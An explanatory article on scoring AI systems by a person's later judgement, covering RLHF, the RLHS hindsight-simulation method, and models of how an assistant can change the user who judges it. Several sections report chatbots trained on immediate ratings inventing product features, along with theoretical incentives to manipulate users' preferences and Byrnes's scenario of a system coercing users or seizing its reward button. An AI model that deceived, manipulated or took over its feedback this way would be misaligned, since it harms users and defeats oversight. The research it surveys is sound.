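# A person's own later judgement as the objective of an AI system

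## What does it mean to score an AI system by a person's later judgement?

An AI system that learns or plans needs a rule for telling better results from worse. A chess program can score a win as one point and a loss as zero, but nobody knows how to write down the rule for an assistant that helps someone eat better, change jobs or repair a friendship. One proposal is to let the person judge. The assistant acts, the results unfold, and the person then says how satisfied they are with what it did. The assistant's goal is to make that answer as favourable as it can. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. Ordinary chatbots already use something similar, though the person usually gives their judgement within seconds.

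### From ratings to a goal

An *evaluation function* is a rule that scores a system's actions or their results. There are two ways to make a system maximise the score. In training, engineers let the system act many times, score each attempt and adjust the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. The score is called a *reward*, and the system's way of choosing actions is called its *policy*. In planning, each time the system chooses, it estimates the score each available action would earn and takes the action with the highest estimate.

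Someone still has to supply the reward. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that in many real problems defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem, and that where taste is the standard a "true" reward may not exist. Hence the turn to human ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, so that it gives a number *r* to any answer. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

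$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of two means a chance of about 88 per cent. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers with a high *r*, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much from the original model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the environment of such a system partly social because the reward comes from a person's judgement or from a model trained to predict it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such a model lets developers collect fewer ratings. Most rewards in RLHF are therefore predictions of what a person would have said. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats even people's actual choices as noisy, partial observations of an underlying utility function, a hidden scale of better and worse. When the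 rating comes late, it matters much more whether there is one such scale and whether it stays the same while the system works.

### What "later" leaves open

An RLHF rater judges an answer after reading it but before seeing what comes of it. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the advice at once, or wait until the television is on the wall. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this difference. It defines two averages of the benefit a person can expect, both using that person's preferences. One takes its probabilities from what the person believes after talking to the system, and the other takes them from a model of the world that does not depend on what the system told the person.

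A *foresight judgement* is an evaluation that a person gives before an action happens, based on the consequences they expect. A *later judgement*, or hindsight judgement, is one they give after the consequences have unfolded. The rating at the end of a chat fits neither definition exactly, since it comes after the assistant's reply but before its consequences have played out. Liang and colleagues class it with foresight because the rater must still guess what those consequences will be.

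Besides when the judgement is made, it matters who makes it. The judge may be the person whose life the system affected or somebody else. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that in many current set-ups the rater is a third party who took no part in the events. The wording of the question matters too, since "Was this reply helpful?" and "Are you glad you did it?" can get opposite answers from the same person on the same day. A system that plans has to act before it can get the answer, so it must rely on a prediction. The judge may also have lived through the result, or only read about it or imagined it. Four kinds of rating differ considerably on these points.

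| Rating | Who judges | When | Question | Given or predicted | Lived through the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up at the end of a chat | The user | Within moments | Was this conversation good or bad? | Given, though a reward model may then predict it for other chats | The chat, yes; what follows from it, no |
| Survey weeks later | The user | After two or three weeks, say | Did the advice make you feel better? | Given | Yes, as far as those weeks reach |
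| Rating entered retroactively | An overseer | At any time after the action | How good was that action? | Predicted when the system acts, sometimes given afterwards | Perhaps |
| "What I would say after long reflection" | An idealised version of a real person | Never, in fact | How good is this action, all things considered? | Predicted only | Only in thought |

The thumbs-up is the easiest of these to collect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, drew on more than 500,000 interactions that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply prompted it.

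*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of such a survey. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and a control group about hobbies. They rated the conversation straight away, and two to three weeks later they answered further questions, including "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The researchers used the answers to study the model and did not train it on them. People who said they had followed the advice answered about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who said they had not. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it is weak evidence that the personal advice helped. A high score weeks later need not mean that the action did any good, because the same people might have felt better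 anyway.

The retroactive rating comes from Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. At every step Arthur takes the action for which he expects the highest approval. Hugh can enter a value for any action at any time, but does not have to. Arthur learns from the values Hugh enters, and so comes to act on a forecast of what Hugh will enter if he rates the action. The essay also raises a more remote question, "What would I say if I thought for a very long time?", whose answer nobody ever observes.

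### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues open with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her and helps her order the fast food. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

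What is good for Alice, what she judges and what she reports usually agree, but here they differ. What is good for her presumably includes her health. Her judgement is her own honest evaluation of how the assistant has served her. Her report is the answer she types or the button she presses. This is a *self-report*, which is what a person says about their own satisfaction, wishes or beliefs, as distinct from those states themselves.

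In the story, Alice's judgement and her report agree, since she is pleased and would say so, but her health has got worse. The three can also differ in other ways. Alice might feel uneasy about the burgers but still press the thumbs-up, because the assistant has been kind or because she wants the pop-up to go away. Or she might hate her diet and say so whenever she can, while her health improves.

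In a narrow enough task, researchers can measure the first of these and compare it with the last. Liang and colleagues did so in a simulated shop, where a chatbot advises customers played by a language model. The customer rates the service from one to five, and the researchers separately compute a "true utility". This is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If a customer needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 for one when the cheapest costs $800, the utility is 0.8. If the chatbot talks that customer into buying a 4K set instead, the utility is −1, even if the customer gives the service a five.

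No such formula exists for Alice. Philosophers still dispute what welfare is for a person whose wants change, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who thinks a good life is just one that satisfies the person living it will say that nothing has gone wrong for her. Even without settling that dispute, one can see approval and welfare diverge in practice. Fortune (2026) reports on an experiment by the economic research network CESifo with 12,365 French adults, half of whom held personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot users thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the conversations may have left them lonelier.

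*Who's in Charge?* reports that conversations in which users had visibly taken on false beliefs got an unusually high share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was unusually low for conversations in which users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. Users had often voiced regret in those conversations. A rating can therefore reflect regret that the user feels before rating the conversation, but not a mistake the user hasn't noticed.

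### The objective in symbols

Stating the proposal exactly requires a symbol for the part of Alice that changes. Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ for a person's *cognitive state*, which is everything in the person that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. They define it broadly because methods that learn from people's behaviour and ratings do not separate a settled value from a passing mood or a plain error. For example, a program that watches a weak chess player may infer that the player is trying to lose. The definition has some odd results. Taken literally, it implies that someone who has just eaten breakfast and does not want another has changed how they evaluate breakfast, much as Alice changed how she evaluates burgers when she lost interest in her health. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count satiety, or a mere change of belief, as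 a change of this kind, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate these from preferences.

Once $\theta$ can vary, the same event can have several scores. Write $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to one step of events, in which the world is in state $s_t$, the system takes action $a_t$ and the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The *final-reward objective* is then

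$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, and $\max_\pi$ means choosing the policy that makes the rest of the expression as large as possible. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over all the courses of events the policy could lead to, weighted by how likely each is. The sum runs over the steps from the first, $t=0$, to the last, $t=H-1$, so $H$ is the number of steps. The small $\theta_H$ is the person's cognitive state after the last step. The objective uses that one state to score every step, including those that took place when the person thought quite differently.

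The same evenings can get very different totals depending on which of Alice's judgements is used to score them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she eats fast food on three evenings and is soothed each time. At the outset she would score any such evening at −5. Her score rises to −1 after the first evening, 2 after the second and 4 after the third. If her initial judgement is used for all three evenings, the total is −15. If she scores each evening as she feels going into it, the total is −5 − 1 + 2 = −4. Under the final-reward objective, all three evenings get a 4, and the total is 12.

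The formula does not specify when the end, $H$, comes. If $H$ is the end of a chat, the score is a thumbs-up on the conversation. Carroll and colleagues class such a rating as close to the final-reward objective, and a thumbs-up after every reply as closer to the evening-by-evening sum. They also fit ordinary RLHF under final reward, by treating each fragment of text the chatbot writes as a step and the rater's verdict as coming after the last one. They say this stretches the idea somewhat, and it requires every rater to come to each answer in the same fresh state of mind. The formula describes a later judgement in the sense defined above only when $H$ is late enough for the consequences to have arrived.

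Two difficulties follow. The first concerns $\theta_H$. The system's actions affect the person as well as the world, which gives the system an incentive to optimise its users, as Yudkowsky describes in *User manipulation*. The system may therefore have changed the person who finally judges it. The second concerns $R$, which should represent what that person thinks, but the system only ever receives what they say.

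## Why wait until afterwards to ask?

A customer who rates a chatbot's advice about televisions immediately after receiving it does not know whether the recommended set has the resolution they need, so their rating rests largely on what the chatbot told them. Training the chatbot for high ratings makes both good advice and rosy descriptions more common, because both please the customer. If the shop has no suitable television, only a rosy description will please them.

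Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In their experiments, chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to invent or exaggerate the good features of products and play down the bad ones, a pattern the researchers call "positive illusion". The customer then buys the television because of these claims. The basic case for asking late is that once the television is on the wall, the customer can see the picture for themselves, and the sales talk affects their rating of the service much less.

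On-the-spot judgement has some value. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. But a chatbot can also recommend the wrong television and give a convincing reason for buying it.

### One purchase, two sets of probabilities

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS, is a training method that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their analysis divides time at a step $k$. Up to $k$ the person talks to the chatbot, and for $N$ steps after that they act. What they get out of it is

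$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

The state of the world is again $s_t$, but $a_t$ is now the person's own action, such as buying a television. The function $r$ gives the reward of each step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The symbol $\theta$ has a narrower meaning than it had for Carroll and colleagues, covering only the person's underlying preferences. Beliefs, and optionally moods, go into a separate internal state $z$, which the conversation can change.

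Let $EU(s,z)$ be the average of $U$ when the world is really in state $s$ and the person acts as someone in internal state $z$ would. The two averages that RLHS compares, the foresight value and the hindsight value, both run over the possible states of the world:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad\quad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

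Here $b$ is the person's beliefs after the conversation, and $P_W$ is the forecast of a *world model*, a program that predicts what will happen. In the foresight value, the internal state $z$ therefore determines both what the person will do and how well they expect that to go. It affects the hindsight value only through what they do, so what a chatbot says can raise that value only by leading the person to act better.

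Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The customer needs an 8K set. The listing for the cheapest one doesn't give the resolution, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it is 8K. If the chatbot admits that the resolution isn't listed, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it says that the set is 8K, the customer becomes 95 per cent sure and buys it. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training therefore rewards the lie if it uses the foresight value, but the honest answer if it uses the hindsight value.

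This still works if the world model is somewhat wrong. If it put the chance of 8K at 40 per cent, the lie would score −0.2 and still lose. At 60 per cent the lie would score 0.2 and win, so training with a bad enough world model would lead the chatbot to give bad advice. But the chatbot cannot raise its score by making the error bigger, because nothing it tells the customer reaches the world model. When the world model is itself a language model, developers can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. This removes the incentive to distort the forecast but does not make the forecast accurate.

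Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the judge needs to see. They assume a judge who compares two courses of events and picks the better one with a probability that depends on the gap in value, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge sees $N$ steps of consequences, the part they have not seen can throw the gap off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

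With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 when the judge sees no consequences, about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. For someone who cares more about the distant future, with $\gamma=0.99$, it starts at 99 and is still about 60 after 50 steps. The theorem deals with consequences that have not arrived yet, and assumes that the judge wants the same things however long the wait.

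### Training on a simulated aftermath

Waiting weeks for every rating would slow training, and making people live with bad advice to train a chatbot raises ethical problems. RLHS therefore shows the judge simulated consequences. In the main experiments, one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the judge. The chatbots being trained were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

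To generate the shop's training data, a program picks one of ten kinds of product and makes up three items, each with a price and eight features. An item's description may confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. The chatbot is given all this information, but the customer has to ask for it. The customer has one absolute requirement and may also want to pay as little as possible. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the items or nothing, and the world model provides information about the outcome. Under "partial hindsight" this information is limited, such as whether the item meets the requirement, while under "oracle hindsight" it is complete. The judge then compares visits to two shops and chooses the more satisfactory service.

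In the comparison condition, which Liang and colleagues call RLHF, the judge answered before learning the outcome. Despite the name, no human rated anything to train either kind of chatbot.

Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training, which the researchers used with two algorithms. PPO, a common choice for the last step of RLHF, trains the chatbot against a reward model. DPO skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred conversations more likely. With PPO and immediate judgements, the Llama-2 chatbot earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true utility averaged −0.71, so most of them must have bought something that failed their one requirement. With partial hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. With DPO, true utility averaged −0.51 with immediate judgements and also reached 0.18 with partial hindsight.

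The researchers then used the small chatbot's own underlying model as the world model. It simulates outcomes less accurately, but true utility with PPO was still 0.12. This is decent evidence that a rough simulation can be enough, provided the sales talk doesn't affect it.

Two other tasks showed the same pattern. In one, a chatbot recommended restaurants to diners who might insist on, say, fresh pasta. In the other, it advised students on online courses. In both, training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training with hindsight raised true utility. Some of the benefit of the shop training also carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On questions from the TrustLLM benchmark that check whether a model makes things up, average accuracy was 0.44 before any of this training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to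 say what pleases the person at the expense of what is true or useful, changed only slightly. The benchmark's score for it, where lower is better, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after RLHF and 0.667 after RLHS.

In one of the failures, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had such racks, at $950 and $770, and the listing for a third, at $584, didn't specify the rack type. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements claimed that the $584 machine had them, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 machine had them, and the customer bought that one. That claim was also false, but the customer would never find out, because the racks on the $950 machine do adjust. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of partial hindsight, which gives no information about the items the customer didn't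 buy. The purchase still scores 0.81 by their formula, so the loss is small. But people looking back on real decisions nearly always have the same limitation, since they know how their choice went and have little idea how the alternatives would have gone.

### Two hundred shoppers

To test whether real people would react like the simulated ones, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant visited one imaginary shop and talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on either immediate judgements or partial hindsight. Participants were given a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature, ask about the price or decide whether to buy. The chatbot's replies were chosen from a prepared set. After deciding, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement,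 everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate judgements (RLHF) | Trained with partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

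The first rating alone would have given a shop no reason to prefer either chatbot, but the second ratings differed by more than a point. Customers who have heard the truth can judge quite well on the spot. Among customers of the RLHS chatbot, the first rating rose and fell with true utility, while among customers of the RLHF chatbot the researchers found no significant correlation.

### A customer whose wishes never change

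In the mathematics of RLHS, $\theta$ has no time index, so the conversation can change what people believe about a television but not what they want from one. The experiments share this assumption. The researchers gave each participant a written requirement at the start and scored the purchase against it, so no participant could decide later that 4K was good enough. The study is therefore good evidence that hindsight protects people from false beliefs about outcomes, but it is no evidence about Alice and her fast food, because she already knows what she is eating. Showing her more consequences would help only if she still cared about them.

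The judges in training were language models, which Liang and colleagues checked against people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The language model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten majority votes is a small test. Participants also seem to have named their preferred shop without learning how the purchase had turned out, so the check mainly supports using the language model as a stand-in for immediate judgement.

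The 200 shoppers' "hindsight" was one fact about an imaginary purchase. The median participant finished the whole session in just under five minutes. They had no time to misremember anything, as later judges do (discussed in a later section), and they never had to live with the television. Whether a television is 8K is also settled before anyone buys it, whereas the consequences of leaving a job continue for years and depend on what the person does next. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

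### Advice about people's own lives

In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, people talked to GPT-4o and answered questions two to three weeks later. Unlike in the imaginary shop, participants brought their own problems and had time to act on the advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine versions of the chatbot. One chatted about hobbies. The other eight gave personal advice and covered every combination of three settings: whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the chatbot had information about the user. About 95 per cent of participants came back for the second session.

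In the second session, 75.6 per cent of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60 per cent even for advice that would be consequential, time-consuming or hard to undo. These are self-reports, and some people may have said they followed the advice because it seemed the right thing to say.

To measure well-being, the researchers combined standard questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies, relative to each group's starting score. By the second session the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and both groups were roughly back to their starting scores.

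A developer who used the first measurement as a reward would have trained the chatbot to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies. The later measurement gives no reason to prefer either topic. On average, talking about a problem such as a relationship, even if uncomfortable at the time, brought no extra benefit a fortnight later. The only setting that made a difference was whether the chatbot had information about the user. People whose chatbot had it scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't, but still no higher than the hobby group.

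Later answers have a weakness too, because an assistant rewarded for its user's later satisfaction would get credit for improvements it didn't cause. In this trial, people who said they had followed the advice had better well-being scores and gave more favourable answers about whether it had helped, even if it was about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The researchers could see this because they had a control group, which an assistant serving one person doesn't have.

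It was a single session with one model, in one country, with a filter that caught the few potentially harmful replies. Other studies mostly also found that the initial effect fades, or left the question open. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's mood more than writing a journal did, especially when the subject was unpleasant, but did not establish whether the improvement lasts. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with them improved their mood for a while but did not improve their long-term well-being.

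Waiting can also confirm a benefit. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot built to help them rethink their beliefs about a break-up. A month later, their scores on a scale of break-up distress had fallen by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group. This advantage was smaller than after a week, and only 173 people responded at one month. A reward given after a month could in principle distinguish this chatbot from one that only cheers people up for an evening.

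### Learning from results

Even raters who haven't been misled may not recognise a good idea. This is Silver and Sutton's main complaint in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both are leading figures in reinforcement learning, and they want AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, and much less from human data. They call on-the-spot rating "prejudgement", as when an expert judges a health assistant's advice without seeing what comes of it. A system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Sutton presented the proposal in his first large public talk after receiving the Turing Award, which Amii recorded as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

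Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the system's environment, such as a resting heart rate or an exam result. People are part of that environment, so their reports count too, such as whether a cake was tasty, how tired they are after exercise or how much their head hurts. Silver and Sutton argue that such reports should ultimately lead to better help than an expert's opinion of the recipe, the exercise programme or the treatment.

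All these reports come after the action, but not necessarily long after. Someone can say at the table that the cake was tasty and learn only months later how it affected their weight. The chapter's list of grounded signals includes "likes", which people often give within seconds. So a reward can be grounded in some effect of an action and still come before the effects that matter.

The passage on steering comes closest to making a person's later judgement the goal. A user names a broad aim, such as getting fitter. A neural network turns measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the network over time. Silver and Sutton describe this as two-level optimisation, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements below it. They add in a footnote that the feedback can also be seen as the single reward that makes up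 the system's overall objective. On that reading, the system would optimise the user's heart rate only as a means to good feedback.

In their chapter, Silver and Sutton sketch this as one possible approach and report no experiment with it. On safety, they argue that people can correct a bad reward before it does great damage, because the feedback will show when the system's behaviour starts to cause concern or distress. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

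Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable enough system could earn these rewards in ways that nobody wants. If steps on a fitness tracker count, it can fasten the tracker to a paint shaker. If the user's feedback counts, it can force the user to give good feedback, or modify the user so that good feedback comes naturally. He thinks the two-level design doesn't help, because the network would be choosing among reward functions that all have such loopholes, and he gives the same answer to the footnote. He thinks correction along the way works only until the system can foresee it and plan around it. These are thought experiments, and a shopping chatbot could do none of this, but they are fair tests of the chapter's proposal because it is about systems that act on their own in the world and pursue goals for years.

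In the comments under Byrnes's essay, a reader worried that people would reward work that merely looks good, and that systems trained on such rewards would never become very capable. Byrnes disagreed. He suggested giving people a reward button and telling them not to press it until they are sure they won't regret it, or letting them undo a press that they do regret. Someone who asks a system to earn a billion dollars can hold back the reward until the money is in the bank and they have checked where it came from. They needn't understand how the system did it, just as a person who knows nothing about making umbrellas can tell whether theirs keeps them dry. Rewards would be rare under this rule, so it would suit only systems that can learn from a few of them, which Byrnes expects advanced systems to be able to do.

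A severe critic of the proposal accepts that waiting makes a rating more reliable, but doubts that waiting is enough for work people cannot judge even in hindsight. His example is AI alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years and a system could earn its reward with arguments that are convincing but wrong. He also expects the button to work only until the system is powerful enough to take it or to brainwash the person who presses it.

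## What happens when the system can change the person who will judge it?

Waiting protects a customer from false claims about a television because nothing the chatbot says can change the television. But over weeks of conversation, an assistant may change what a person enjoys, fears or thinks worth the trouble. Under the final-reward objective, the person as they are at the end scores the whole interaction. The assistant can therefore raise its score either by doing more of what the person values or by leading the person to value what it does. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two, so a system that maximises the score will change the person whenever that raises the score more.

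Yudkowsky points out that, unless its designers prevent it, even a system whose goal is only to carry out instructions will predict more success in futures where its users give it easier ones. Alice's assistant, for example, would succeed more often if Alice asked for less.

### A decision process in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set $S$ of states the world can be in, a set $A$ of actions, a function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that scores each step. The person whose approval counts appears only through $R$, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a *dynamic-reward* MDP, or DR-MDP:

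$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle\qquad\text{with}\qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The new set $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state the person could reach. $T$ now gives probabilities for the person's next cognitive state as well as for the world's next state, so one action can change both. As in the final-reward objective, each cognitive state has its own reward function, which also scores steps when the person is in a different state. People do make such judgements, as when someone objects today to being happily brainwashed tomorrow.

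A DR-MDP does not specify which scores to add up. If one policy is best by every reward function, the designer can choose it. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to pick a rule $U(\xi)$ that gives a whole course of events $\xi$ a single number. The final-reward objective is one such rule. Another is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the person's reward function at that step and gave Alice's three burger evenings a total of −4. Treating the person's mind as part of the state of the world does not avoid the choice, because someone would still have to decide which state of mind to use in scoring each step.

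People also change without any help from AI, so a claim of influence needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction baseline*, which is how the person's evaluations would have developed had the system done nothing. Write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of always doing nothing, and $\xi^\theta$ for the sequence of the person's cognitive states. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

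$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person develop differently than they otherwise would have. If even one optimal policy leaves their development as it would have been, there is no incentive in this sense.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example concerns Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Nothing else in the world changes. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

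| Bob's cognitive state | The system does nothing | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Each row gives an opinion about every step. Natural Bob would want the system to keep the material from him even if he had become a believer, while influenced Bob would want the system to show it to him even if he had stopped believing.

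Under real-time reward, the first act of influence gets a reward of $-100$ because natural Bob scores it, and each later one gets $100$. Over $H$ steps, constant influence therefore gives a total of $-100+100(H-1)$, while leaving Bob alone gives $10H$. Under final reward, the Bob who exists at the end scores all the steps, so constant influence gives $100H$ and leaving him alone still gives $10H$.

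| Number of steps | Real-time reward: leave Bob alone | Real-time reward: influence him | Final reward: leave Bob alone | Final reward: influence him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 400 |

With real-time reward, influence pays once there are three steps. With final reward it pays at once.

The two objectives differ in whether they count natural Bob's objection. Suppose he minded ten times as much and scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000. Under real-time reward, the system would then need 13 steps to make converting him worthwhile. Under final reward, his stronger objection would make no difference, because only the converted Bob's judgement counts. This is why Carroll and colleagues call the final-reward objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

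A defender of real-time reward might say that −100 is the wrong number, because if Bob truly hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers to match, natural Bob could raise his in response, and so on without end.

The two Bobs disagree about what the system should do, but a system can be rewarded for influencing someone even when their original and changed selves agree. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while their changed self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves would tell the system to leave them alone. Carroll and colleagues use the example against real-time reward, which favours influence at every step but the last because the changed self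 scores both actions higher. Final reward also favours influence with these numbers. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while leaving them alone for two steps and changing them just before the final judgement scores 25 + 25 + 20 = 70.

When the results of every action are certain, the final-reward objective can be rewritten to show why:

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\;\max_{\pi\,:\,\theta_H=\theta}\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

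The inner part finds the best the system can do if the person ends up in cognitive state $\theta$. The outer part then picks the $\theta$ with the highest total. A system that maximises the person's final judgement therefore also chooses who makes that judgement, and it will choose whichever reachable version of the person gives the highest marks.

### Long and short horizons

The number of steps that a system takes into account is its *horizon*. Real-time reward made Bob safe for two steps and unsafe for three, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that generalises this. It assumes a finite world without chance, in which the person has only two possible cognitive states, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and cannot go back after changing. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the very long run, starting from world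 state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$:

$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Let $s_0$ be the state in which everything starts, $s'$ the state just after the act of influence, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence the person. If there is a policy $\pi$ such that

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_{\text{new}})-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_{\text{old}})>\epsilon$$

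for some positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed person can be kept happier on average than the unchanged person ever could be, a system that looks far enough ahead will change them.

In the proof, the system takes a certain number of steps to reach the point of influence and loses a fixed amount on the way. From then on it gains more than $\epsilon$ per step over any policy that leaves the person alone, so after enough steps it has made up the loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops, but the same reasoning applies to him, with averages of 100 and 10. It also doesn't cover final reward, where the system has even less to make up because the old self's scores for the early steps don't count.

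Making a system look only one step ahead does not always prevent it from changing the user for the worse, as Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows. A recommender can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait with a misleading headline. The clickbait gets more immediate engagement, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and then everything scores lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives clickbait a 3 and news a 2, while a disillusioned user gives clickbait a 0 and news a 1. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, because 3 beats 2. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 4, while news followed by clickbait earns 5, so a system that looks two steps ahead starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps serving news and never serves the clickbait it had planned for the second step.

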